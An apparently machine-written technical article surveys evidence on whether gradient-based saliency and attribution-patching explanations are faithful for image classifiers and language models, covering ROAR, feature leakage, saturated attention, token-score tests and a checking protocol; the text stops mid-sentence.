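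The researchers did the same with a network for handwritten digits, changing the pixel range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0]. The maps from the gradient and guided backpropagation stayed the same, while those from gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline changed. In the new range, black is −1 and white is 0, so gradient times input gives the digit's white strokes a score of zero, and Integrated Gradients compares the digit with an all-white image instead of an all-black one. This is less a defect in Integrated Gradients than a reason to specify the baseline as a particular image instead of as zero.

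A shift can also be deceptive. To make gradient times input display a chosen picture s for a particular image, one can solve for m:

$$m_i=\frac{s_i}{\partial f/\partial x_i}-x_i$$

Kindermans and colleagues chose a drawing of a cat and kept each mᵢ between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. Gradient times input then showed a cat as the explanation for a digit. Integrated Gradients did the same with either a zero baseline or a uniform image at the lowest pixel value. Averaging over noise doesn't help, because SmoothGrad has the same problem as the method it averages. A smoother network wouldn't help either, since the shift changes neither L nor K.

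Guided backpropagation and the gradient both pass this test because neither multiplies by the input. But guided backpropagation does poorly when the weights are random, so passing one of these tests is weak evidence that a method will pass another.

### Removing pixels and retraining

When a faithfulness test removes the highest-ranked pixels, a network may do badly only because it has never seen images like that. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there.

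Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore removes the top-ranked pixels from all training and test images and trains a new network on the result. A better ranking should make accuracy fall further. They checked the test on artificial data with 16 inputs, only 4 of them informative, by ranking the uninformative inputs first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all the uninformative inputs (75% of the total) had been removed.

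On ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs, Hooker and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels and trained five networks for each variant. Removing the pixels ranked highest by the gradient, Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation always did less damage than removing random pixels. A simple edge filter did at least as much damage as these methods. Averaging 15 noisy copies with SmoothGrad didn't fix the problem, but two variants did far more damage than random removal. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the noisy gradients, and VarGrad computes their variance. For each pixel's derivative g, the two are related by

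$$\text{average of }g^2=(\text{average of }g)^2+\text{variance of }g$$

When the noisy gradients mostly cancel, the first term on the right is small and the two methods nearly agree. Hooker and colleagues found this for many images.

VarGrad measures how much a derivative varies around an image, which depends on the network's curvature rather than its slope. In a linear network, VarGrad gives every pixel a score of zero, even if some have large weights. Its success suggests that networks have the most curvature with respect to the pixels of objects in a photograph, but it does not make VarGrad a good guide to the effect of changing a pixel. Hooker and colleagues leave open why the two variants work so well.

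Part of the advantage may come from the test itself. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR and ROAD are both persistently biased towards blurry maps, and ROAD is the score on which Bhusal and colleagues' smoothed networks did slightly better. Removing the pixels that a blurry map highlights takes out solid patches, while using a speckled map leaves neighbouring pixels from which a newly trained network can fill in the gaps. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects.

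The gradient's poor result may also be partly due to the signs of its scores. Squaring the scores, without averaging over noise, raised the gradient from worse than random to slightly better than random. Squaring cannot change a ranking by absolute size, so the original ranking must have depended on the signs or on how the colour channels were combined.

More fundamentally, ROAR tests a new network rather than the one being explained. If the original network relies on a pixel but its neighbours contain the same information, removing that pixel does not lower the new network's accuracy. The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class, for example when the removed pixels form the outline of a bird. ROAR therefore gives more information about which pixels are indispensable in the data than about which ones a given network uses.

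### Comparing the highest and lowest gradients

Shah and colleagues adapted ROAR to test whether pixels with large gradients matter more than pixels with small ones. Their measure, DiffROAR, trains one new network on images that keep only the top k% of pixels and another on images that keep only the bottom k%:

$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k)=\text{accuracy}_{\text{top }k\%}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{bottom }k\%}$$

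A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the pixels with the smallest gradients contain more usable information than those with the largest.

Ordinary ResNets had negative scores on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet when k was below about 40%. Simpler networks had positive scores on photographs of house numbers but were close to random on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10 with k = 20%, three other convolutional networks scored from about −5 to 2 percentage points after ordinary training, compared with roughly 15 after adversarial training.

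Adversarially trained networks had positive scores on all four datasets, and stronger adversarial training gave higher scores. This is close to a deliberate test of smoothness, but adversarial training also changes which features a network uses. The experiment also did not measure K or vary the input dimension separately.

DiffROAR also retrains networks, so it relies on the assumption that the new networks learn the same features as the original. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and built BlockMNIST to check the result on data where the right answer is known.

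### How features leak from one image to another

BlockMNIST consists of the two-part images mentioned earlier, with a handwritten 0 or 1 in one square and an uninformative pattern in the other. Ordinary networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions. Their gradients still highlighted both squares.

Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage because they think the highlighting comes from other images that have their digit there. To test this, they trained networks on images with the digit always at the top, and the gradient then highlighted only the top square. When they moved the digit to the bottom, these networks were right about 55% of the time, so the networks had not learned to detect it there.

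SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and occlusion also highlighted both squares when the digit could be in either. Occlusion covers a patch of the image and measures the change in the output, so its result suggests that the network responds to changes in the uninformative square, as the gradient indicates. This is compatible with the blanking experiment, because the output can change without changing the predicted class.

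The random starting weights seem to matter less. Across four image datasets, the gradient's values after training were at least ten times as large as its values before training, and the two were uncorrelated. The component that Melamed and colleagues' theory describes as left over from those weights was therefore at most a small part of these gradients.

Shah and colleagues also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified setting. Each input consists of several blocks of numbers. One block, chosen at random from the first half of the blocks, contains a fixed pattern multiplied by the label, which is +1 or −1. Blocks in the second half never contain the pattern, and every block has faint noise. The classifier is a ReLU network with one hidden layer of unlimited width.

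The proof uses Chizat and Bach's result that training such a network, if it converges, produces a classifier with the largest possible margin. The margin is how far the output for the hardest example is on the correct side of the decision threshold, given a limit on the size of the weights. Shah and colleagues show that there is a maximum-margin classifier whose gradient has the same length in every block of the first half and is zero in the second half. This gradient correctly excludes the blocks that never matter, but it doesn't show which block contains the pattern in a given input.

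A small example shows why a large margin favours this. Suppose there are ten inputs, one of the first five is +1 or −1, and the rest are zero. If a unit's squared weights must add up to 1, a unit that weights the first five inputs equally gives each a weight of 1/√5, or 0.45. Its sum then changes by 0.45 whichever of the five carries the signal. If the network instead divides its capacity among five units that each take one input, only one unit responds to the signal, and the output changes by 0.2. Ignoring biases, adding up the inputs gives the larger margin.

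Leakage occurs in this example even though the sum is linear, so a lack of smoothness can't be the cause. K is zero and the gradient gives the exact effect of any change, but it doesn't show where the signal is in this input. Only a fifth of the gradient's squared length falls on the signal, and with 100 possible positions the share would be 1%. Multiplying the gradient by the input would mark the signal correctly here because all the other inputs are zero. That reason doesn't apply to BlockMNIST, where the uninformative square is not blank.

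The theorem guarantees only that such a classifier exists, but in an experiment on the ten-input data, ordinary networks with 10,000 hidden units did put equal weight on all five inputs. After adversarial training with changes of up to 0.35 per input, the gradient marked only the signal.

This is probably because an attacker can change the sum of five inputs by 5 × 0.35 = 1.75, which is more than the signal of 1. A robust network has to ignore small values at each position and respond only to large ones, so its gradient is zero everywhere except at the signal. With only two possible positions, the attacker could change the sum by just 0.7, and adding up the inputs would still work. Adversarial training usually makes networks smoother, but here it improves the gradient by making the network less linear, because there are several inputs to attack.

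### Searching for an unknown cue

An auditor looking for a spurious cue usually doesn't know what the cue is. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted cues in training images and confirmed that the resulting networks relied on them. They tested whether explanations could reveal the cue to a user unaware of it. Attributions and two other kinds of explanation were ineffective, particularly for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background.

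A saliency map is poorly suited to detecting a cue such as background blur. Blur affects a large area, and the map can at most show that the background matters, not that its sharpness does. Someone who already suspects blur could sharpen the background and run the network again, but they would then owe the finding mostly to their suspicion rather than to the map.

Attributions also indicated that networks relied on a cue they did not use. Such false alarms are a serious problem when few networks rely on the cue. If 10 of 100 networks rely on it, and an attribution flags 80% of those and 30% of the others, it flags 8 networks correctly and 27 wrongly. Only 23% of the flagged networks rely on the cue, even though the attribution is much better than guessing.

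Users may not act on the attributions they are given. Shah and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Adebayo and others in which people failed to identify defective networks from attributions and relied mainly on the networks' predictions.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. It assesses a method by comparing its explanations for networks that rely on a cue with those for networks that don't. If the two sets differ, the explanations contain information about the cue. But an auditor with only one network can't make this comparison, and may not recognise the cue's effect in a single map.

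### Agreement with human annotations

Researchers also compare saliency maps with regions that people have outlined, such as an abnormality that a radiologist has marked on a chest X-ray. The outline shows where the abnormality is, but not which parts of the image the network uses. If one hospital treats most of the severe cases and prints a label in the corner of its X-rays, a network may learn to rely on that label. A saliency map that highlights the label would then be correct, but it would score badly because the label lies outside the outline.

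A map can also match the outline for reasons unrelated to training. Edge detectors often highlight features that seem relevant to a class, and Adebayo and colleagues warned in 2018 that this puts observers at risk of confirmation bias. To check for this, a researcher can shuffle the diagnoses and train a second network on them, as in their label test. If the second network's maps overlap with the radiologist's outlines just as well, the overlap is not evidence that the first network learned to use those regions.

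To find out whether a network uses the outlined region, the researcher has to change that region and rerun the network. The replacement should look like healthy tissue, because a network may react to a grey box as Hooker and colleagues' network reacted to missing pixels. If the output hardly changes, the network probably doesn't depend on the abnormality for that X-ray, even if the map matches the outline well.

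## Evidence from language models

Researchers can make a pixel in an image slightly brighter, but they can only keep, remove or replace a word in a sentence. Gradient explanations of language models therefore describe changes that no edit to a real text could make. Researchers also use gradients to estimate which internal parts of a model matter, and they can check those estimates by changing the parts and running the model again.

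### From a vector to a token score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector of numbers for each one. If each vector has 4,096 numbers, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has about 4 million input values. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of only about 50,000 tokens, each with one vector. These vectors are isolated points, so a slightly altered vector corresponds to no token, whereas a real image can change a little and stay on the data manifold.

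The model's formulas still work for any vector, so backpropagation gives a derivative for every number. To get one score per token, researchers have to combine thousands of derivatives. If eᵢ is the vector of token i and gᵢ is the part of the gradient that belongs to it, two common scores are

$$\|g_i\|\qquad\text{and}\qquad g_i\cdot e_i$$

Suppose a token's vector is (2, 1) and its gradient is (3, −4). The first score is the unsigned length of the gradient, 5. The second is gradient times input, summed over the vector, which is 6 − 4 = 2. It predicts that the output would fall by 2 if the vector were replaced with zeros, but a vector of zeros doesn't correspond to a word either.

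When a real word with vector e′ replaces the original, the gradient predicts a change of gᵢ·(e′ − eᵢ). If e′ is (1, 3), the predicted change is −3 − 8 = −11, which isn't apparent from either score. A replacement can change all 4,096 numbers in the vector, and the step between two given words can't be made smaller to reduce the Taylor error.

### Replacing an activation, and estimating the result

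An activation is a value or vector that the model computes on the way to its output. Activation patching measures an activation's importance by replacing it with the same activation from a run on a different prompt. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 Small should continue with "Mary". In a second, corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt, inserts one activation from the original run, and measures how much the logit for "Mary" rises relative to the logit for "John".

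Each replacement takes a separate run of the model. Attribution patching estimates all of them from a single gradient. If a is an activation in the run being changed, a′ is its replacement and M is the measured output, the estimate is

$$M(a')-M(a)\;\approx\;(a'-a)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

This applies the first-order approximation behind saliency maps to a specific change inside the model. It takes one forward pass for each prompt and one backward pass. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. Replacing each head's output separately at each of 100 positions takes 120,000 runs, and Nanda calculates that attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster. Replacing single neurons would take far more runs. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B for a 1,024-token prompt.

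### Where the estimate agrees with the replacement

Nanda compared the two methods on GPT-2 Small. The estimate was good for the outputs and internal parts of attention heads, but bad for the first feed-forward layer and for the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. It recovered the broad outline of a circuit (a group of components that together perform a task) that other researchers had already found for this kind of sentence.

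The size of the change explains much of the difference. A head's output is a small part of the residual stream, whereas replacing the whole stream changes everything that later layers read. Each layer also rescales the stream to a standard size before using it. As a simplified example, dividing the vector (z, 1) by its length makes its first entry z/√(z² + 1). The slope at z = 0 is 1, so the linear estimate is that raising z to 3 increases this entry by 3, but the actual increase is only about 0.95. Nanda suggests a different reason for the first feed-forward layer, which in GPT-2 Small acts largely as an extension of the token vectors. Its output takes a limited set of discrete values, so a linear approximation is unlikely to work there.

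*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), by Syed, Rager and Conmy, applied the estimate to the connections between components. The estimate agreed only weakly with the results of actual replacements (R² = 0.27), and the best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531. The researchers took the slope to suggest that the estimate overstates a connection's importance by about a factor of two.

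The regression slope is weaker evidence of overestimation than it seems. In an ordinary regression, the slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. The correlation here is √0.27, or 0.52, which is close to the slope, so the estimates and the true effects had almost equal spreads, and scatter alone would produce a slope of about 0.5. One outlying connection provides better evidence. When the researchers moved its activation gradually towards the replacement, the effect levelled off, so the initial gradient did overestimate the effect.

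Despite the weak agreement, Syed and colleagues found that this method was better at finding circuits than earlier automated methods, which make the actual replacements. Finding a circuit mainly requires separating a few important connections from many unimportant ones, and an estimate can do that even if it gets most of the individual effects wrong.

Gradient-based estimates of the effect of replacing activations don't always work. *Failure by Interference* (2025), which studies why language models make mistakes in balancing parentheses, tried them in preliminary work. The resulting circuits did not account for enough of the model's performance, so the researchers made the replacements instead. They counted a circuit as faithful if it preserved 90% of the correct token's logit, on average, when activations from a corrupted prompt replaced everything outside it.

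### Saturated attention

The clearest failure occurs inside attention heads. For each token, a head computes a query, and for each token it can look back at, a key. The dot product of a query and a key is a score, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights. When only one key changes, its attention weight is an S-shaped function of its score s:

$$w(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Here s is measured relative to the other tokens' scores. At s = −10, the token gets almost no attention from the head, and the weight and its slope are both 0.000045. Suppose a replacement raises s to 2. The rise in weight estimated from the gradient is 12 × 0.000045, or 0.0005, but the actual rise is 0.88. If the logit rises by 3 per unit of attention weight, the true effect on the logit is 2.6 and the estimate is 0.0016, so a researcher who ranks components by the estimate would miss this one.

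The gradient fails because it is tiny at the starting point and the replacement is large. A lack of smoothness is not the cause, since the second derivative of this function never exceeds 0.1. At s = −10, the second derivative is about as large as the slope, so the estimate is off by about 10% after the score has moved by only 0.2. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the general rule that a small attention weight α becomes large only after its score has changed by about ln(1/α), which is 10 in this example.

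The gradient can also overestimate the change in the weight. At s = 0, the slope is at its largest, 0.25, so if the score rises by 12, the predicted rise in the weight is 3. But the weight cannot exceed 1, and its true rise is 0.5.

Kramár and colleagues found many such misses in Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters. They replaced activations from the prompt "City: Barcelona, Country:" with those from a prompt about Beijing. Many of the components that the estimate wrongly ranked as unimportant were queries and keys, and replacing them substantially changed an attention weight. Their correction recomputes the softmax exactly with the new query or key, then uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

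Saturation may matter less for larger replacements. When *Whose Effect Is It?* replaced a model's whole internal state but held the attention weights fixed, 90% of the effect remained, so most of it did not depend on changes in attention. Learned interventions search for a direction in which to change the state. When they produced effects outside the intended route, those effects came largely through attention weights. Such interventions can change a score enough that the model attends to a token it had ignored, and a local gradient predicts such a change poorly.

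### Effects that nearly cancel

Kramár and colleagues describe a second way the estimate can miss important components. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects can have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, giving −9.9, the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

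Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In the example, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 10. Blocking the component's own layer gives zero, and blocking any other layer still gives 0.1. For a model with 36 layers, the researchers' formula gives an average of 0.38, which is closer to 1 than the original estimate but still too low.

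For example, GradDrop raised three neurons in Pythia-12B from a low rank. For two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times as large as the total effect, as expected if direct and indirect effects partly cancel. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect effects. GradDrop helped less when effects were averaged over many prompts, because effects that cancel for one prompt often don't for another.

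The researchers compared methods by counting the forward passes each needed to find the components with the largest true effects, including those used to confirm each candidate. They used Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The prompts included pairs about cities and names, a set of 120 name pairs, and two unrelated passages of ordinary text. Attribution patching did better than every alternative that relied on actual replacements, such as replacing random groups of components and comparing the results, and the corrected version did better still. On the unrelated passages, it was only somewhat less effective.

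This is some of the best evidence for gradients from tests on real networks, but it depends on how the researchers used them. They used the gradient to choose which replacements to make first, so false alarms added only a few runs. They also replaced random groups of the remaining components and used the results to put a statistical upper bound on the largest effect they might have missed.

### Averages, second derivatives and altered backward passes

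In 2024, Hanna and colleagues introduced a variant of attribution patching that averages gradients along the path between the two runs, as Integrated Gradients does. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses this variant to find circuits and describes it as a more accurate approximation to activation patching than the original method.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) keeps the original gradient and adds the next term of the Taylor series. For a replacement δ = a′ − a, with H the matrix of second derivatives at a,

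$$M(a+\delta)-M(a)=\nabla M\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta+\text{remainder}$$

Computing the middle term requires only the product Hδ, not the full matrix H. The paper treats this term as the dominant part of the error. That is reasonable for moderate changes but fails for saturated attention, as the example above shows. The table compares estimates of the increase in the attention weight when the score rises from −10 to 2.

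| Method | Estimated rise in attention weight |
|---|---|
| Gradient at the starting point | 0.0005 |
| Gradient plus second-order term | 0.0038 |
| Gradient at the midpoint | 0.21 |
| Average gradient at five evenly spaced points | 0.90 |
| Softmax recomputed exactly | 0.88 (correct) |

The second-order estimate is still about 230 times too small, but it is useful as a warning. The added term is six times as large as the original estimate, which shows that the linear approximation is inaccurate here. If every component needs its own product Hδ, correcting the estimates for all of them takes at least as much computation as replacing them, so the correction is most useful for a few components or as a spot check.

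*RelP* (2025) introduced relevance patching, which changes the backward pass instead and leaves the forward pass as it is. It multiplies the difference between the activations by a modified gradient. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists replacement rules for several parts of the model, including activation functions σ with σ(0) = 0. Relevance patching takes its rules from an older method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which usually replaces the derivative σ′(u) of such a function with σ(u)/u, the average slope between zero and u.

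At u = −0.75, GELU's output is −0.17 and its derivative is almost exactly zero, so the ordinary gradient predicts that changing u has no effect. The modified rule instead uses the ratio of output to input, which is 0.23. If u changes to zero, the ratio predicts a rise of 0.17, which is correct. If u changes to 2, it predicts a rise of 0.62, but the true rise is 2.12. The modified rule is therefore exact for removal, where u is set to zero, but only a rough guide to other replacements. Because it no longer gives the model's derivative, it has to be justified by comparing its predictions with the effects of actual replacements.

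*RelP* made that comparison on 100 prompts of the John and Mary kind, using eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Relevance patching correlated more closely with activation patching than the ordinary gradient estimate did, especially for the residual stream and the outputs of feed-forward layers. Nanda had found the ordinary gradient estimate weakest in much the same places. The comparison covers only one kind of sentence, so it doesn't show how well the rules work for other tasks.

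### Testing token scores against random words

Gradients have a more mixed record at identifying important words in a prompt. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested whether the 20% of tokens with the highest scores preserve a model's prediction better than random sets of the same size. They used seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, up to 500 examples per dataset and 50 random sets per example. The win rate is the share of random sets that the chosen tokens beat, so 50% is chance.

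They measured how much of the prediction survives as

$$\frac{\text{score with only the chosen tokens}-\text{score with no text}}{\text{score with the full text}-\text{score with no text}}$$

In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a positive-sentiment score of 0.78, compared with 0.50 for no text. Deleting every word except "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, which keeps 79% of the increase over the no-text score. Replacing the other words with random words from other reviews gives 0.61, which keeps only 39%. The same two words therefore look about twice as important when the other words are deleted as when they are replaced.

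The table gives the gradient's win rates with deletion for four of the models. SST-2 contains single sentences from film reviews, and IMDB contains whole reviews. In e-SNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in AG News, it identifies the topic.

| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5B) | 56.0% | 42.6% | 29.5% | 48.7% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 42.4% | 68.6% | 83.7% | 44.2% |
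| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 46.0% | 47.4% | 97.2% | 42.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 55.4% | 91.4% | 53.9% | 55.1% |

Gradients can do very well on language models. For Llama 3.1 on e-SNLI, the gradient scored 97.2%, the best result in the study for any method, and it still scored 90.1% when random words replaced the deleted ones. For Llama 3.2 on the same task, the gradient scored about 84% with deletion and 83% with replacement, while a score based on attention weights fell from 86% to 43%.

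Across all seven models and four tasks, however, the gradient did worse than chance in 14 of 28 cases with deletion, compared with 4 for attention. Rankings with no information would also fall below 50% about half the time, but they would stay close to 50%. Basu and Chakraborty's confidence intervals extend about 2 to 6 percentage points either side, so chance could explain a score of 48.7% but not 29.5% or 97.2%. The gradient is therefore informative for some combinations of model and task and misleading for others. In several film-review sentences, it ranked "a" above words such as "gorgeous" and "witty", and did worse than every random set.

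Some of the worst results come from GPT-2, which could hardly do the task, and there may be little to explain in a model's guesses. In a separate test that varied the instructions, GPT-2 was right on only 31% to 34% of the e-SNLI examples, about what guessing among three answers would give. Its gradient win rate ranged from 14.7% to 68.6% depending on the wording.

The derivatives can also be correct when the win rate is poor, because they measure the effect of small changes, while the test removes four-fifths of the text at once. A model's output may be very sensitive to a small change in the vector for "a", even if the model can't recognise a positive review without "gorgeous".

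Basu and Chakraborty left Integrated Gradients out of their tests on large models because it needed too much memory, but they did test it on BERT, an older and smaller model. On IMDB reviews, the plain gradient was significantly better than random for 57.4% of examples and Integrated Gradients for none. On SST-2, neither method was significantly better than random for any example.

### Controlling how many words remain

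Some tests of token scores use each score as the probability of keeping that token's vector. A token with a score of 0.9 keeps its vector 90% of the time, and otherwise the vector is replaced with zeros. Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that a method with higher average scores therefore keeps more of the text. On IMDB reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept an average of 80 words and the plain gradient kept 21. The random scores did better at preserving the prediction (0.132 against 0.087), presumably because they kept nearly four times as much text.

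They solved this by raising all of a method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text. For example, squaring scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 lowers their average from 0.5 to 0.36 without changing their order. They repeated the comparison at shares from 5% to 95% and averaged the results.

With this correction, gradients did preserve predictions better than random scores. Huang and Chan tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three classification tasks and two that involve writing longer answers. Averaged over the tasks, the plain gradient scored 0.500 against 0.427 for random scores on one model, and 0.467 against 0.365 on the other. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients did about equally well.

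The reverse test removes high-scoring tokens and measures how much the model's predictions change. The plain gradient clearly beat random scores on one model (0.878 to 0.779) but not on the other (0.490 to 0.499). On SST-2, the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients all did worse than random on both models. Basu and Chakraborty used a different intervention and also found that gradients performed poorly on these short sentences, so it is less likely that either result comes only from how the researchers removed words.

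Most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the text remained. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need context to do the task or the methods misrank the most important words. Either way, the result suggests caution about explanations that highlight only a few words, since readers tend to assume those words are enough for the prediction.

### Following influence through generated text

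When a model writes several steps before its answer, the prompt may affect the answer mainly through those steps. Adding up the direct scores from prompt to answer misses this indirect effect. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) connect each generated token to all earlier tokens, using scores from gradients or any other attribution method. They set negative scores to zero and scale the rest so that the scores leading into each token add up to 1.

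Suppose the first generated token gets 0.9 of its influence from prompt token A and 0.1 from prompt token B. The second gets 0.8 from the first generated token and 0.2 from B. Counting only direct influence on the second token gives A nothing. Multiplying along the routes gives A 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and gives B 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. If W is the table of all direct influences and I is the identity matrix, the total along all routes is

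$$W+W^2+W^3+\cdots=W(I-W)^{-1}$$

Walker and Ewetz tested Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on tasks that required finding several pieces of information and reasoning in steps. They report that the graph improved the faithfulness of existing attribution methods by up to 40% on average. This improvement is relative to the same methods without a graph, so it doesn't establish that the resulting scores are accurate.

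When the base scores are gradients, errors can also multiply along a route through intermediate tokens. Setting negative scores to zero hides tokens that make an output less likely, as "not" might. Multiplying derivatives also doesn't capture how changes to the prompt affect later tokens, because generation is not continuous. If the model always picks the most likely token, a slight change to the prompt usually leaves an intermediate token unchanged, so it has no effect along that route. A larger change can switch the token and alter everything after it.

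### Changes of the size that people make

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, object that gradients describe much smaller changes to the input than the ones people ask about, such as removing a word. They argue that ordinary training does not encourage a model to be nearly linear over changes as large as removing a word, or robust off the data manifold, and that a user may have no way to check whether it is either.

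The argument is consistent with the error bound and with the failures in attention heads, but the paper supports it with reasoning and earlier work rather than a new experiment on gradients. The researchers also work for Guide Labs, which builds an alternative. Their model, Steerling-8B, is trained to fill in hidden tokens, so inputs with hidden tokens are familiar from its training. They report that its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

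Anyone who can run the model can check a gradient-based explanation of its input by removing a sample of words and measuring how often the gradient correctly predicts the change in output. Removing each token of a 1,000-token prompt in turn takes 1,000 extra forward passes, which is practical for many purposes, but replacing each of 2.7 billion neuron activations is not. The case for using gradients is therefore much stronger for neuron activations than for input tokens.

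## What evidence should be required before a gradient explanation is trusted

People use gradient explanations to support several different claims, and a test that can refute one claim may be irrelevant to another. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that three common faithfulness tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output that an attribution predicts and the actual change. Sufficiency measures how far the output falls when only the selected words are kept, and comprehensiveness measures how far it falls when those words are removed.

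Suppose a classifier gives "superb and moving, never dull" a 0.9 probability of being a positive review. The probability stays at 0.9 if only "superb" is kept. It also stays at 0.9 if "superb" is removed, because "moving" has the same effect. It falls to 0.5 if only "never" is kept, and to 0.6 if "never" is removed. "Superb" is therefore the better explanation by sufficiency, and "never" is the better one by comprehensiveness. Neither measure is wrong, since "superb" is enough on its own and "never" is needed to offset "dull".

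Shanklin and colleagues trace such disagreements to three choices: what the explanation claims, which comparisons bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. They argue that the setting has to justify these choices. Their example is the notices in which American lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the rejection. In one bank's proposed procedure, the setting justified some of the choices but did not settle the others.

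| Claim | Evidence required | What would refute it | Popular tests that cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output is locally sensitive to this input | A correct derivative and a stated radius | Changes within the radius whose effects differ from the prediction | Deletion curves, overlap with human outlines |
| Changing this input by this much will alter the output | Actual changes of that size | A different measured effect | Completeness, stability scores |
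| The model relies on this feature | Realistic changes to the feature, and a comparison with random and simple rankings | No effect, or no advantage over those rankings | Randomisation checks, ROAR |
| This explanation will help a person with the end-task | A trial of that task | People do no better with the explanation than without it | Any test that involves no people |

### Checking a derivative and its radius

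One can check a derivative by raising and lowering the corresponding input value by a small amount h and dividing the difference between the two outputs by 2h. The step can't be too small, because networks usually compute with about seven significant digits. For a logit near 10, rounding can shift the output by about 0.000001. For an image with 3,072 values and a gradient of length 1, a typical derivative is 0.018. With h = 0.00001, rounding changes the estimate by about 0.05, which is more than the derivative itself. With h = 0.001, the error is only about 0.0005.

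A gradient is faithful only in a tiny region around the input, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), so a claim of local sensitivity needs to state a radius and the error measured within it. Research on other local explanations often reports both. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) draws 50,000 samples within a stated radius and reports the typical error of a simpler model that imitates the original. *ABLE* (2025) reports R², the share of variation in the original model's outputs that the simpler model predicts, on inputs the simpler model was not trained on. But it tests each competing method in that method's own neighbourhood, so the test may be easier for methods with smaller neighbourhoods.

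An error also needs something to compare it with. An attribution that scores every input zero predicts no change, so its infidelity is simply the average squared change in output. In an illustration by Sarpong and Commey, the infidelity for a credit model's probability is 0.012, a typical error of 0.11. If the probability typically changes by only 0.1 in the test, predicting no change would be more accurate. A relative error makes this visible:

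$$\text{relative error}=\sqrt{\frac{\text{average of (predicted}-\text{actual)}^2}{\text{average of actual}^2}}$$

Predicting no change always gives a relative error of 100%.

### A protocol for one image classifier

The correlation between predicted and actual changes is a useful second measure. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) introduced a test of this kind, Sensitivity-n, which sets n randomly chosen inputs to zero and correlates the sum of their scores with the fall in the output. It uses 100 random subsets for each n, with n ranging from one to about 80% of the inputs. The protocol below instead changes the inputs by graded amounts, to find where the gradient fails.

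Before starting, the user fixes the network, the logit, three sizes of change and a rule for stopping. Here the pixel values run from 0 to 1, the sizes s are 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and the rule requires a correlation of at least 0.9 and a relative error of at most 20%. At each size, the user:

1. makes 100 random changes by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every value, and runs the network on each altered image;
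2. makes two targeted changes by moving every value by s in the direction that the gradient says will raise the logit, and then in the opposite direction;
3. compares each actual change in the logit with the predicted change, ∇f(x)·δ.

If a change would take a value outside the permitted range, the user shortens it and bases the prediction on the shortened change. For the targeted changes, the predicted rise or fall is s times the sum of the absolute derivatives. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use the same formula to predict how much an attack of a given size raises the loss.

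The numbers below come from an imaginary classifier with 3,072 inputs. If p is the change that the gradient predicts, the actual change is

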